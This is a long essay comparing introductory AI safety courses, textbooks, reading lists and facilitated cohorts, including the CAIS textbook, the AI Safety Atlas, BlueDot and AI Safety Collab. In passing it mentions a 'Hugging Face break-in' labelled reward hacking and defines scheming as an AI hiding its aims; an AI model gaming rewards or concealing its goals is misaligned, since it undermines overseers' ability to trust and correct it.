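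Introduction to ML Safety has only one lecture on interpretability, listed as transparency, but its outline is the only one of the four with practical work on the subject. In a programming task, students use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics. Participants in the 2023 run chose two of four coding tasks, so some may have finished the course without trying this one.

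The order is almost reversed for competition between developers. Hendrycks gives this topic 14 pages of his first chapter and all 84 pages of the chapter on collective action problems, nearly 100 pages in total and about ten times as much as he gives to interpretability. The collective action chapter covers the prisoner's dilemma, as when two companies both skip their safety tests, and what happens when the same parties meet repeatedly.

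Repetition can make testing worthwhile. Suppose each company earns 3 if both test and 1 if both skip, and that if only one skips, the skipper earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, skipping always earns more. Now suppose that after each release there is a probability *p* of another round, and that each company tests until the other skips, then never tests again. A company that keeps testing can expect 3/(1 − *p*) in total. A company that skips gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Testing earns at least as much if *p* is one half or more. A company that expects to compete for years can therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, but it loses that reason if it thinks its next model will end the contest.

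Hendrycks then covers bargaining, including two reasons why rivals may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. They may not trust each other to keep it, or they may lack information about each other's strength or intentions. An online appendix covers evolutionary game theory. A student who had worked through all this could judge a proposed pause on AI development by asking whether the parties will deal with each other again, whether they could detect cheating, and what each would gain from it.

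The Atlas covers race dynamics in less depth, within its chapters on risks and governance. A reader should be able to explain why competition matters and name policies that might restrain it, such as chip controls, but not work out when an agreement is likely to hold. MIT's outline doesn't mention competition between developers, but the syllabus includes US export controls on China, so the class probably discusses rivalry between the two countries. The closest lecture in Introduction to ML Safety, on cooperative AI, covers conflict between AI systems rather than between the companies that build them.

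### Whether a first course should be broad

The main reason to teach the risks together is that they interact. Suppose a company rushing to release a model spends too little on security, and criminals steal the model and use it to attack a hospital. The attack is misuse, but competition and a careless organisation made it possible. Hendrycks discusses such connections at the end of his first chapter, and CeSIA similarly argues that no single safeguard may be enough, so people will probably need several at once. This is a good reason for the field as a whole to know all the topics, but a weaker reason for every member to know them, since someone can do excellent work on interpretability without understanding bargaining theory.

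The second, more practical argument is that newcomers don't yet know where they fit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says its facilitated course will particularly help people who want to see how they could contribute, through research or in other careers. An economist who began with Introduction to ML Safety might reasonably conclude that she had nothing to offer the field. She would learn otherwise from a single chapter of the CAIS textbook, and after ten pages on interpretability she would know whether she wanted to read more.

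Critics can object that ten pages, or half a week, mostly teach vocabulary. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* argues that researchers are unlikely to make much progress until they understand existing work, and no course that touches on eleven topics in 20 hours can provide that understanding. The usual reply is that students can go on to further courses, such as BlueDot's separate technical course. This is a good answer for people who continue, but those who stop after the introduction may overestimate what they know. Course makers can reduce that risk by asking for arguments on both sides, as MAIA does.

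Another complaint is that the courses leave out theoretical work on alignment. Agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, has no unit in any of the four outlines, and BlueDot removed it from an earlier version of its own course. A reasonable defence is that most beginners would get little from one week on such an abstract subject, and that it would suit a later course for people who already know the basics. If advanced AI arrives soon, slow theoretical work may also come too late to be useful. But a mathematician who would be good at this research can't choose it without having heard of it, and a page of explanation with some further reading would take up very little of a course.

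Breadth isn't the only reason for omitting theory. Introduction to ML Safety is the narrowest of the four courses, and its makers left out purely theoretical work because it lacked an empirical component, rather than for lack of hours. The broader texts still include some theory. Hendrycks spends five pages on why seeking power can be rational, and the Atlas explains how training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own.

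The Atlas, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues, opens with three chapters that survey capabilities, risks and strategies, intended as preparation for the more detailed chapters that follow. Each chapter takes just under two hours, so a newcomer with ten hours could read the survey and two other chapters, perhaps governance and evaluations for someone interested in policy, or specification and generalization for a programmer.

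## A single textbook or a list of selected readings

A student who reads only a few chapters of the Atlas still gets one team's explanations, while a course of selected readings may include several authors in an evening, each writing for a different audience. Both kinds of material can draw on the same paper. BlueDot and both textbooks, for example, have used *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on how governments might regulate the most capable AI models.

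- BlueDot set the paper itself as a reading in BlueDot Impact's *AI standards and regulations*, a unit from 2023.
- CeSIA retells part of it. In CeSIA's *National Governance*, a section of the Atlas, students learn that regulators need ways to set safety standards, to see what developers are doing and to enforce the rules. CeSIA credits Anderljung and colleagues with this scheme and adds its own examples, such as how a company might protect a model's source code from theft.
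- Hendrycks covers regulation in his own words and lists the paper among the readings for his governance chapter.

BlueDot students read the original argument with all its qualifications, but have to work out how it fits with the next reading. The Atlas gives a shorter version that fits the rest of the book, though students have to trust CeSIA's summary.

Selected readings may use the same terms in different ways, which can confuse students unless the course maker adds notes or a facilitator explains the differences in the discussion. Textbook authors choose the material, write it and decide how to use the terms, which gives them more control but takes far more work.

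A textbook takes more work than a reading list, especially to update. A course maker can replace a link with a better article in minutes. In its 2025 funding application on Manifund, the Atlas team estimated that properly upgrading one section takes 20 hours or more, and each chapter has three to five sections. For nine chapters, that comes to 540 to 900 hours, or 14 to 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. These upgrades involve new research and diagrams, so correcting a date or a law would take much less time.

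### The making of the two textbooks

Hendrycks wrote the textbook to consolidate knowledge about AI risk that was spread over several academic disciplines. CAIS put the text online in 2024, and CRC Press published the print edition with a 2025 date. OAPEN, an open-access library, has had a free copy since 5 December 2024. In a message to a mailing list, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, Smith (2025) also mentions a free audiobook and lecture slides for teachers.

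The open-access edition of Hendrycks's textbook has a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and share it non-commercially but not distribute altered versions. For example, a lecturer who notices that a chapter is out of date can't publish a corrected one without permission.

The Atlas grew out of a university course. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who now directs CeSIA, taught the Turing Seminar at two of the French écoles normales supérieures and had loosely based its syllabus on AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), as BlueDot then called its courses. When CeSIA announced its founding, it said it was turning the accredited course into a textbook. Segerie's co-author, Markov Grey, had been a participant or facilitator in five AISF cohorts. During his first, in 2022, he wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the syllabus. Other groups shared the summaries, and according to the first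 application on Manifund, they helped inspire the book.

The team worked for seven or eight months without funding. Ryan Kidd, who makes grants through Manifund, then gave the project the minimum it needed for Grey to start full-time. Kidd thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to pay for the project, but it contributed to the first six months. He also urged the team to find editors with experience in strategy and governance. CeSIA's head of policy, Charles Martinet, later became a contributing author.

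When the team applied to Manifund a second time, Grey was still the only full-time worker. The team asked for €47,000 to continue for six months and improve four chapters, or up to €183,000 for a year with translations, videos and paid facilitators. Funding also affected what the Atlas covers. The first outline had ten chapters, and the only one that never appeared was on agent foundations, the theoretical subject that all four outlines in the previous comparison leave out. The second application proposed it again as a new chapter, but only at the €183,000 level. CeSIA evidently thought the subject belonged in the book but gave other work priority.

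Kidd expected the online Atlas to have the MIT License, an open-source licence that lets anyone change and republish a work. A volunteer could then, in principle, fix a chapter that CeSIA had no time for. The team also built a system that turns edits in shared documents into web pages and printable files.

The first application was mainly for finishing the core text, but the team hoped to eventually add interactive exercises, perhaps including small grid worlds showing how a system learns the wrong goal. In a later progress note on the same Manifund page, Grey reported simpler features. The site shows live forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, and hovering over a technical term brings up a definition from AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site.

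The team began using AI tools to search hundreds of papers, posts and transcripts at once for its newest material, the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 3.7 for the older ones, but the team had also become more experienced at writing by then, so the tools may not be the reason. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) is a literature review on the same subject as the evaluations chapter. It gives other researchers something to cite, which matters because, as the team complained to funders, academics get little credit for explaining other people's work.

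### The argument for one text

The first Manifund application contains the fullest argument for a textbook. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI safety courses rely heavily on a patchwork of links to blog posts and research papers.
- These pieces differ in technical depth and in style.
- The differences are a serious barrier to coherent learning.
- One continuous text would therefore teach the subject better.

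The team's claim about links was fair when they made it and still is for many courses. They looked at courses around the world and found that many used BlueDot's syllabus or a small variation on it, so a weakness in that syllabus would have spread widely.

The pieces in a list of selected readings may use different terms for closely related problems, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming", and a beginner can't tell whether these are four ideas or one. Many posts also assume background that newcomers lack. A student who follows a link to fill the gap may find another unfamiliar idea and another link, so what looks like half an hour's reading can take up an evening.

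A textbook solves this only for people who read nothing else. The Atlas calls the problem shown by the Hugging Face break-in reward hacking, while CAIS calls it proxy gaming. Anyone who reads both books, or moves on from either to research papers, still has to learn that the terms overlap. The Atlas wasn't fully consistent either. In 2025 the Atlas told funders that its chapter on generalization still needed to separate several ideas, including scheming (an AI system hiding its real aims) and situational awareness (its knowledge of its own circumstances). It also said that its early chapters made too few connections between concepts, although these helped students most.

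The premise about learning is the weakest of the three. Grey noticed that about half the participants in his AISF cohorts had left by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly at the end. But he reports that they mostly complained that they couldn't keep up, or that the advertised reading times were far too low. A course maker could address these complaints about quantity by setting fewer readings or giving accurate times, and a textbook of over 600 pages could easily make them worse. The Atlas team responded by writing a one-page summary of each chapter and a one-paragraph summary of each section, and putting proofs and code in appendices.

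The application also claims that 90% of participants at ML4Good, a series of training camps, preferred a draft of the textbook to BlueDot's materials. It doesn't give the number of people asked or the question they answered. CeSIA says it created ML4Good, and Segerie had taught at six of the camps, so some students may have been judging their own teacher's book. The figure is still some evidence that participants liked having a single text, but nobody tested whether they learned more from it.

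Even if all three premises are true, a new textbook isn't the only remedy. Grey's one-page summaries gave AISF students a common explanation of every reading, and a short glossary would have defined many of the terms. Both take far less work than writing a book.

For this reason the second Manifund application makes a more general argument, based on Chris Olah and Shan Carter's essay on what they call research debt. Explaining an idea well takes the same effort for one reader as for a thousand, but every reader of a bad explanation has to struggle with it separately. If the Atlas team spends 20 hours on a section and the new version saves each reader ten minutes, 120 readers will together save as much time as the team spent. This only holds if the section stays correct long enough for 120 people to read it. A reading list can't save readers this time when nobody has written a good explanation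 to link to.

### One view and no original papers

A textbook risks replacing many views with one. For example, Hendrycks's textbook covers the claim that natural selection may favour selfish AI systems, which is one of his research topics, and that chapter's recommended readings include his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. A reading list could pair the paper with a critic's reply. The textbook presents the claim in the same tone as the prisoner's dilemma, which almost nobody disputes, so a beginner may not notice that the claim is much more contested.

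Hendrycks sometimes presents both sides himself. On whether AI will make the economy grow explosively, he explains how AI systems could act as extra workers and researchers and so speed up their own development. He also gives reasons for doubt, including limits on land and energy, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slow adoption by businesses. The reader can compare both sides in a few pages that use the same terms throughout, which is rarely possible with two separate papers. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who endorsed the book, recommends it even to people who disagree with some of its arguments.

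Reading lists reflect a point of view as well. Whoever compiles the list decides which critics to include, and students can't tell which ones were left out. A list of 20 authors can look more balanced than it is if they all come from the same few organisations. With a textbook, readers at least know whose judgement they are relying on. Segerie, for instance, wrote a well-known post against most of the usual reasons for thinking interpretability will help with safety, yet the Atlas has a full chapter on it. Readers can read the post and judge whether the chapter is fair.

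I would not press this reply too far, because summaries can mislead even when their authors mean to be fair.

Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use the Atlas's risks chapter at a training camp, watched a talk based on it and praised its clarity in a comment on Manifund. He also found two places where the speaker had left out a qualification. The talk made one study on AI and dangerous pathogens sound alarming without mentioning that the AI systems' plans contained critical errors that would have made them fail. It also described a study in which student teams got past the safety checks of companies that sell DNA, but didn't mention that a leading expert had advised them. A newcomer who didn't know the papers, as Acelas did, would have remembered both results as more frightening than they were.

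Both textbooks give references, so students can check claims like these. One student praised the Atlas for its citations and looked forward to following them up. In practice, a group that meets every week will read little beyond what its facilitator assigns. People who hope to do research also need practice in reading papers, which often use inconsistent terms and leave assumptions unexplained. A textbook removes these difficulties, which is a reason to assign at least one paper alongside it. This matters less for someone who only wants to understand the debate.

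### How quickly the material ages

Governance is a good test of how well each kind of material lasts, because laws and companies change on known dates. The table compares statements in the two textbooks with the situation in December 2026. The Atlas statements come from a copy of CeSIA's section on national governance that was online in November 2025.

| Textbook | What students read | Situation in December 2026 |
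|---|---|---|
| The Atlas | President Biden's 2023 order requires developers of large models to report on training and safety tests | The US government has rescinded the order |
| The Atlas | EU duties for general-purpose AI models start on 2 August 2025 | The duties have begun |
| The Atlas | The EU's Code of Practice for these models is "currently under development" | The European Commission published the code in July 2025 |
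| The Atlas | The US and UK have AI Safety Institutes | Both governments have renamed their institutes, and neither name now includes "safety" |
| CAIS textbook | OpenAI is a limited partnership that caps its investors' returns | OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, without the cap |

The Biden order is the most serious case. CeSIA describes it in the present tense, as a set of measures that will shape AI development in the United States, and a student could think that American companies still have to file these reports. The order had been revoked about ten months before the date of the November 2025 copy. CeSIA also lists only the institutes, the EU's AI Act and the order as current initiatives. *AI Governance Handbook* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds binding laws in Colorado, Texas and California, national AI statutes in Korea and Japan, and a round of amendments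 to the EU's Act.

The Atlas now has a newer web address, so CeSIA may have corrected the section since. But governance wasn't among the four chapters the team planned to improve with the smallest grant. The team had warned funders that its content "could become outdated faster than we can update it manually". If the AI tools didn't help enough, the team expected to cover fewer topics or ask for money to hire more researchers and editors.

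Other parts of the same section have lasted well. Regulators still lack technical expertise and still need standards, information and enforcement powers, and the explanation of why companies may not regulate themselves adequately depends little on who is president.

Hendrycks built most of his book from material of this second kind, which the Center for AI Safety called "time-tested" when it launched the book. In his governance chapter, he explains standards, liability and taxes in general terms. For example, he points out that liability has a limit, since no company could pay for the harm of a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred. That will still be true in 2034. But because he keeps to general terms, a student can finish his account of national regulation without a clear idea of which rules apply to AI companies today.

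Some of his examples are out of date. Besides the account of OpenAI, his pages on who owns AI companies were written before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The open-access edition also has mistakes. It dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to 2016 instead of 2014, and one cross-reference shows the typesetter's code "chap:CAP" instead of a chapter title. An author can quickly correct a website, but not copies already printed.

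CAIS doesn't seem to have revised the online governance chapter much. In July 2026 the web edition of Hendrycks's textbook had the same eight chapters as the printed book, plus appendices. In August the governance chapter's introduction still listed scenarios for the speed of AI development as a topic, though that topic now has its own section in chapter 2, and the newest item in the chapter's reading list was from 2024. CAIS may have corrected individual sentences later in the chapter, but a thorough revision would probably have started with the introduction.

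BlueDot's 2023 unit shows how a reading list goes out of date if nobody changes it. Besides *Frontier AI Regulation*, students read *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* and *Safety Evaluations and Standards for AI*. All three still explain why governments might want to test and regulate powerful models, but a student who read only these in December 2026 wouldn't learn what governments have done since. This is less of a problem than in the Atlas, because a 2023 paper has its date at the top and readers don't expect it to describe the present. BlueDot has also replaced the course that most newcomers start with, which it could do without rewriting any papers.

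A reading list stays more current if somebody maintains it. The readings in MIT's *AI Governance & Liability*, the seventh week of MAIA's programme, range from a 2023 proposal for checking computing companies' customers to an article on version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic adopted that version in February 2026, so MAIA must have added the article within months. MAIA dates the article to 2025, which can't be right, but the link still leads to recent material. If MAIA's volunteers stop looking for new policies and good articles about them, their list will go out of date, as BlueDot's old unit did.

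The International AI Safety Report had the same problem with a much larger team. According to a summary on the website of Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, the team decided that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. It now issues short updates between full editions and leaves the main report unchanged.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also supplements its textbook with a newsletter, which covers events that the textbook can't. In 2026 it devoted issues to the US-China dialogue on AI, the White House accord with six AI companies and the US midterm elections. The Coursera course, which Hendrycks calls an "abridged and updated version" of the textbook, does more to keep the material current. Two of its three modules cover what AI can do today and governance, which go out of date faster than the textbook's other subjects, such as game theory and safety engineering.

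But the shorter Coursera course doesn't correct the textbook, so readers who want more detail on corporate governance will still find an outdated description of OpenAI there. Those who use both may notice that the two disagree and have to guess which is right, though it is probably the newer course. The course will also become outdated, and CAIS will then have two texts to maintain.

### Mixed forms

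Few courses use only one kind of material. Hendrycks ends each chapter with recommended readings, and the list for collective action problems includes Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and James Fearon's 1995 article on why rational states go to war. Students can read the original arguments after learning the basic terms, and classics don't need replacing every year. Most are whole books, though, and few people will finish Schelling's in the week between meetings.

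Course makers add their own writing to reading lists. BlueDot's 2023 unit had a note on the purpose of the session, and MAIA tells participants what they should be able to explain after each week. A paragraph before each reading could also warn students that "reward hacking" in the paper means the same as last week's "specification gaming", or that a law mentioned on page 4 no longer exists. This would deal with much of the Atlas team's complaint about terms, and the course maker would only have a few paragraphs to keep up to date. It wouldn't help with a paper that is too hard for beginners.

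A textbook chapter can also be one item on a reading list. The Atlas team suggested this in its first Manifund application, offering the interpretability chapter as preparation for more specialised programmes. BlueDot has used some of Segerie's writing in its interpretability curriculum. A group that likes the Atlas but distrusts its account of American law could keep the rest of the governance chapter and replace the part on the Biden order with a recent article on current US rules, though its facilitator would need to know that the order is no longer in force.

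## Who leads the discussion: online cohorts, local groups and study alone

Someone who reads the Atlas alone has no facilitator to point out what is out of date. Whether a newcomer gets this help depends on who organises the teaching, which may not be the organisation that wrote the material. CAIS and BlueDot have both written material and organised teaching. AI Safety Collab, which relies on volunteers, forms groups around other organisations' texts. University and city groups do the same for their own members, and some learners have no group.

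*What we learned from training EA community members*, written by organisers who had worked with BlueDot Impact on its facilitator training, distinguishes facilitation from instructing and lists skills such as asking good questions, helping people feel heard and managing disagreement. According to BlueDot's *Facilitator Training*, facilitators should also help participants build relationships and find ways to contribute later. A person could do most of this well without knowing much about AI.

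### How a CAIS cohort works

People had to apply for the first round by 31 May 2024, and it was due to start around 8 July. The Center for AI Safety planned to ask accepted applicants when they were free and schedule each group's meetings to fit. It also aimed to group people with similar experience. If enough applicants were interested, it might run an advanced track without the weeks on AI fundamentals and catastrophic risks.

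Each group then met by video for two hours a week over nine weeks, with an experienced facilitator. The first meeting was for introductions and discussing what everyone wanted from the course. The other eight covered material participants had studied beforehand.

Four weeks of project work followed. Participants could choose any topic related to the course, with suggestions from CAIS if they wanted them, and decide how much time to spend on it. They still met their group online for one or two hours a week to report progress and get feedback. At the end, they shared their projects with the other participants and could receive a certificate. Someone who went to every meeting would spend 22 to 26 hours with the group over the whole course, about as long as BlueDot's introductory course takes including reading.

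CAIS singled out its favourite projects from the spring 2025 cohort, including Devina Jain's rubric for deciding how much to trust a language model's benchmark scores and Alexander Golubski's work on the prospects for centralising computing power in China by 2030. Jain had to go well beyond the CAIS textbook, which barely covers evaluations.

CAIS ran at least four rounds: one that began in July 2024, spring and summer cohorts in 2025, and one that began in November 2025. The July 2024 and November 2025 rounds were both scheduled for 13 weeks, so the format seems to have stayed the same. In May and October 2025, Edson, recruiting for CAIS, invited political scientists and international relations specialists through a professional mailing list. In the October notice, Edson described the course as a way for experts to use their skills in AI safety and gave them one week to apply.

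No later cohort is known, though at the pace of 2025 CAIS would have started at least two more by the autumn of 2026. On the course homepage that November, Hendrycks recommended the Coursera course and mentioned no new intake. In practice, the Coursera course has replaced the cohorts as CAIS's offer to newcomers, although CAIS doesn't appear to have said that the facilitated course is finished. Coursera students get a more recent version of Hendrycks's account of the risks but have no group to discuss it with.

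### Teaching from the Atlas

CeSIA leaves most of the teaching to others. Organisers can send it a plan for a new course, and it offers public facilitation guides, resources for instructors, help with curriculum design, and certificates naming both CeSIA and the Atlas. The usual attendance requirement is 80%, which allows one absence in a course of five, seven or eight meetings.

The resulting courses have little in common except the book. At the two écoles normales supérieures, the book is part of a master's programme with seven two-hour sessions and a project. A student group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver runs a seven-week reading group, and ML4Good has used the book in a ten-day camp. Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group, has also taught from it. In Dubai, AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* offered an eight-week course in person for up to ten people.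 According to the Atlas team's own account, AI Safety Atlas' *Impact*, use of the book spread with minimal marketing, and institutions came back to it term after term. The list of courses does show several repeat users.

In its funding application on Manifund, the Atlas team reported that facilitators needed better supporting materials to run effective discussions. Facilitators from 13 university groups had asked in 2024 for discussion guides, PDFs and printed copies. The team proposed better guides if it raised €94,000, and a paid facilitator programme if it raised €134,000. By October 2025 CeSIA was offering the guides, but its list of support for organisers didn't include paid facilitators.

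Under its 2026 terms, BlueDot Impact lets any group use its discussion documents, facilitator templates and training exercises without asking permission. The group can issue a certificate for its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but not one for completing BlueDot's course. BlueDot also allows official local cohorts and pays their facilitators, who must have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply. Every participant must apply through BlueDot, and the cohort doesn't go ahead if too few applicants are good enough.

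Employers and other programmes therefore have a better idea of what earning a BlueDot certificate involved. CeSIA's approach helps a new group more, because the group can offer its members a certificate from a known organisation in its first term.

### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab began on a smaller scale, with its German branch, AIS Collab Germany, running alignment and governance groups in winter 2023 and summer 2024. The branch then advised organisers to use stable material, such as BlueDot's, until their own textbook was more mature. *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) describes a plan to let groups in the next round choose between the CAIS curriculum, BlueDot's materials and the Atlas.

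AI Safety Collab no longer offered the CAIS option when it opened sign-ups for spring 2025. It ran a technical track using the Atlas and a policy track using BlueDot's readings, and the summer round had the same two tracks. In winter 2026 it offered only the Atlas, with four weeks of discussion instead of eight.

The division of labour changed less. The central team handles administration, while local organisers publicise the course and look for facilitators. In the winter 2026 round, AI Safety Collab expected the local work to take an organiser 2 to 10 hours a week before the course and at most 3 hours a week once it had begun. In the summer 2025 round, groups without their own facilitators could still take part because AI Safety Collab pooled facilitators from all the groups.

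AI Safety Collab has trained 173 facilitators over 11 rounds, according to its Better Futures Fellowship page. It could not pay them in winter 2026 because it lacked funds. Evander H. and colleagues described the arrangement as a "peer facilitation model", so many facilitators probably know only a little more than their groups.

One way to help such facilitators is to plan the session for them. *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course* (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026) describes how the fellowship does this. Before each meeting, participants spend 30 to 45 minutes on a written exercise and paste it into a shared document, which also contains timed activities that use what they wrote. In the week on who might end up controlling AGI, for example, each person describes a way that power could become concentrated, and the group then looks for points where somebody could stop it. The facilitator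 mostly has to keep time and draw people out, and groups with very different facilitators will still do roughly the same things.

#### Whether a central team saves work

The case for AI Safety Collab rests on the claim that a central team saves local groups work. The fullest version comes from gergo (2025), in *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)*. Student organisers are in effect running a small educational charity alongside their degrees, gergo argues, and an introductory course takes up most of the time they have for it. A central team could do the administration for many groups at once. This would also help when an organiser graduates, since a successor who can't spare ten hours a week might still be able to lead one discussion. Chris Leong, who has organised courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, agreed that far more people would volunteer to facilitate than to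 handle the logistics. (gergo is not a neutral party, and mentions running an organisation that does marketing for such groups.)

Adam Jones, replying for BlueDot, said it had tried this with a few groups and found that a third party can add more work than it saves, especially in a small course. Each group wanted something different, such as its own facilitators, other readings or a translation. When a facilitator fell ill or a room was unavailable, there was one more organisation to consult. Jones would rather give groups templates and simple tools that they can use without help. gergo answered that most groups would accept a standard course in return for the time saved, particularly if they couldn't otherwise run one.

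They disagree mainly about how much a local group needs to change, and AI Safety Collab's record gives each some support. Groups kept joining a fairly standard course, but the organisers also kept reducing the options. One would expect that from Jones's experience, though lack of money or staff could also explain it.

The few figures on organisers' working time are inconclusive. AIS Collab Germany reported spending 9 to 10 hours on organisation for each participant who completed the course. A student organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, reported spending about 150 hours on an independent eight-week course with around nine people a week, or about 17 hours per person. The two organisers may not have counted the same tasks, and a second course in Christchurch should take less time than the first.

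#### The fellowship and the introductory course

The Better Futures Fellowship ran from 31 August to 1 November 2026, according to *Applications Open* (2026). AI Safety Collab ran its introductory course in almost the same months of 2025. The fellowship replaced the course for that half of the year, and beginners lost out because Lili and colleagues were looking for people such as BlueDot's graduates.

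The change may not be permanent. Lili and colleagues called the fellowship a pilot. ENAIS had also tried a more advanced course before (*Applications Now Open for Deep Dive*), and AI Safety Collab then ran another introductory round in January 2026. Sign-ups for that round opened only on 19 December 2025, so AI Safety Collab could still announce one for early 2027.

### Groningen, Montréal and MIT

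Local groups can change their syllabus and keep everything else. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, the Netherlands, had taught AI Safety Fundamentals for two years to more than 40 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. It switched to the CAIS course in the 2024–25 academic year because it wanted a broader scope, as it explains in *Courses*.

AISIG also adapted the course. It taught on site and split students into a technical and a governance cohort, mainly because they had either a technical or a legal background. The technical cohort had extra sessions on subjects the CAIS textbook covers only briefly, such as adversarial attacks and mechanistic interpretability. The governance cohort spent the additional time on case studies. AISIG admitted students selectively and added an event where they could meet AI safety experts.

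AI Safety Montréal, a local group, teaches BlueDot's syllabus in person. Its *AGI Strategy course* meets on five Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December 2026, with 10 to 12 people and one facilitator, Étienne Langlois. The readings are in English, and the discussion can be in English or French. The Montréal course and BlueDot's own both take about five hours a week, but the Montréal group spends three hours in discussion and BlueDot's spends two. This leaves the Montréal participants about two hours for readings and exercises that BlueDot expects to take three, so they will probably have to skim or put in extra time.

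The Montréal group follows BlueDot's syllabus, so it also gets updates without having to write them. Its first session includes a case study of the Hugging Face incident, which had happened only four months earlier. A group that relies on BlueDot has to accept BlueDot's judgement about what matters or add its own sessions, as AISIG did.

MIT's student group, MAIA, instead moved all the reading into the meetings, both in its spring 2026 course and in the virtual summer course that followed. AI Safety UCI, a student group at the University of California, Irvine, also has participants do all the reading in meetings, which last 1.5 to 2 hours and include discussion and dinner.

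Reading during the meeting avoids a common problem in discussion groups, where some members haven't done the reading. Everyone has just read the same pages, and the teaching assistant can explain an unfamiliar term before anyone gives up on the article. But the group gets through much less material, and someone who misses a week misses the reading as well as the discussion.

| Programme | Material | Preparation each week | Meeting each week | Setting |
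|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, over five weeks | BlueDot's selected readings | 3 hours | 2 hours | Online |
| CAIS facilitated course | CAIS textbook and lecture videos | 2 to 3 hours | 2 hours | Online |
| AISIG, Groningen | CAIS course with extra sessions | 2 to 4 hours | 2 hours | In person |
| AI Safety Montréal | BlueDot's selected readings | About 2 hours | 3 hours | In person |
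| AI Safety UCI | Selected readings | None | 1.5 to 2 hours, including reading | In person |

Meeting in person is easiest at a university, where many members are on campus anyway and rooms may be free. gergo prefers meeting in person where possible, but finds it complicated to coordinate once there are six or more groups. Leong thinks the case for central online courses is strongest for a national organisation with members in many cities.

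### What a facilitator is worth

Facilitated courses get people to do the reading, but much of that effect comes from the group. Two friends who agree to discuss a chapter every week will also feel bad about turning up unprepared. BlueDot suggests that groups of friends and colleagues use its free materials, and its discussion documents would give the two friends something to do when they meet. Having a facilitator doesn't guarantee commitment either, since many people left Grey's facilitated cohorts.

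Correcting mistakes does require someone who knows more than the group. Acelas noticed the missing qualifications in a talk on AI and pathogens because he had read the studies. A trained facilitator who hadn't read them could have led a lively discussion in which everyone accepted the frightening, unqualified version. An expert is much better at catching such mistakes than a well-prepared peer, but newcomers can hardly judge the difference themselves, so it helps to ask who will lead their group and what that person has worked on.

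Participants get contacts mainly through the organisation behind their group. BlueDot gives participants in its official cohorts access to its online community and career support. It also asks independent groups to report outstanding participants, so it may still hear about a student in a small local course. AI Safety Collab asks its local organisers to talk individually with keen participants after the course. A local group can also introduce newcomers to people in their city, which an international online cohort seldom can.

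Discussion leaders are either paid or volunteer their free time. In early 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals offered facilitators £1,180 for one group, according to *Why facilitate?*, or almost £150 per participant in a group of eight. This covered the facilitator's training, an icebreaker, eight discussions and four project sessions. A second group added £940, since the facilitator needed training only once. The pay was £27 to £40 an hour, including preparation.

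Courses that rely on volunteers avoid that cost but are fragile. In summer 2024, AIS Collab Germany had nine facilitators for nine groups, so it had nobody to replace a facilitator who dropped out. Places are also limited. The courses in Montréal and Dubai took about a dozen people or fewer. Taking a local version of BlueDot's course doesn't guarantee a place on the official one.

Lens Academy is trying to get around these limits. It accepts everyone without an application and aims to spend less than $10 on each additional student. Its software schedules the groups and lets a student who can't make one meeting join another group that week, which handles some of the coordination Jones complained about. Between meetings, an AI tutor asks students to explain an idea in their own words and helps them improve the answer. This could reveal a misunderstanding that a student might hide in a group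 of eight, although the tutor can also make mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Lens Academy still wants people to lead the weekly discussions, and its founders were asking for volunteers in early 2026.

Studying alone has none of these limits. There is no deadline or selection, and a reader can pause for a month. The DeepMind course at least has exercises to test understanding, as Vika and Shah pointed out when they announced it. For a 75-minute course, it would hardly be worth arranging a meeting with a facilitator. Meeting to discuss the material is more worthwhile for a textbook of several hundred pages, and someone who can't find a cohort for it could start by asking one other person to read it too.

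## Whom each course is written for

A course's intended audience can be defined by what people must already know, whom the course maker tries to recruit, or what it hopes they will do afterwards, and these don't always match. The CAIS facilitated course requires no technical knowledge, but in 2025 CAIS advertised it to university researchers. Google DeepMind's course takes little more than an hour, though its makers hoped that some viewers would apply for research jobs.

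| Course | Knowledge required | People the makers addressed | Hoped-for next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to ML Safety | Deep learning, calculus, and either linear algebra or statistics | Machine-learning researchers and undergraduates | Empirical safety research |
| CAIS facilitated course | No technical knowledge | People from many fields, including political science | Using their own expertise in AI safety |
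| CAIS Coursera course | None stated | Newsletter readers without a technical background | None stated |
| DeepMind short course | None stated | Students, researchers and professionals with an hour to spare | Further study, or a job at Google DeepMind |
| Harvard's CS 2881R | Proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning, Python | Harvard students | Work in AI safety for any employer |

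### Introduction to ML Safety

Introduction to ML Safety, which CAIS released in 2022, is the clearest case of a course written for one audience, machine-learning researchers. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* calls Richard Ngo's curriculum, which BlueDot grew out of, the best conceptual overview of the field. But it says most existing material assumes "higher-than-average openness to AI x-risk" (existential risk). CAIS wanted to bring in more machine-learning researchers and couldn't assume they shared that openness.

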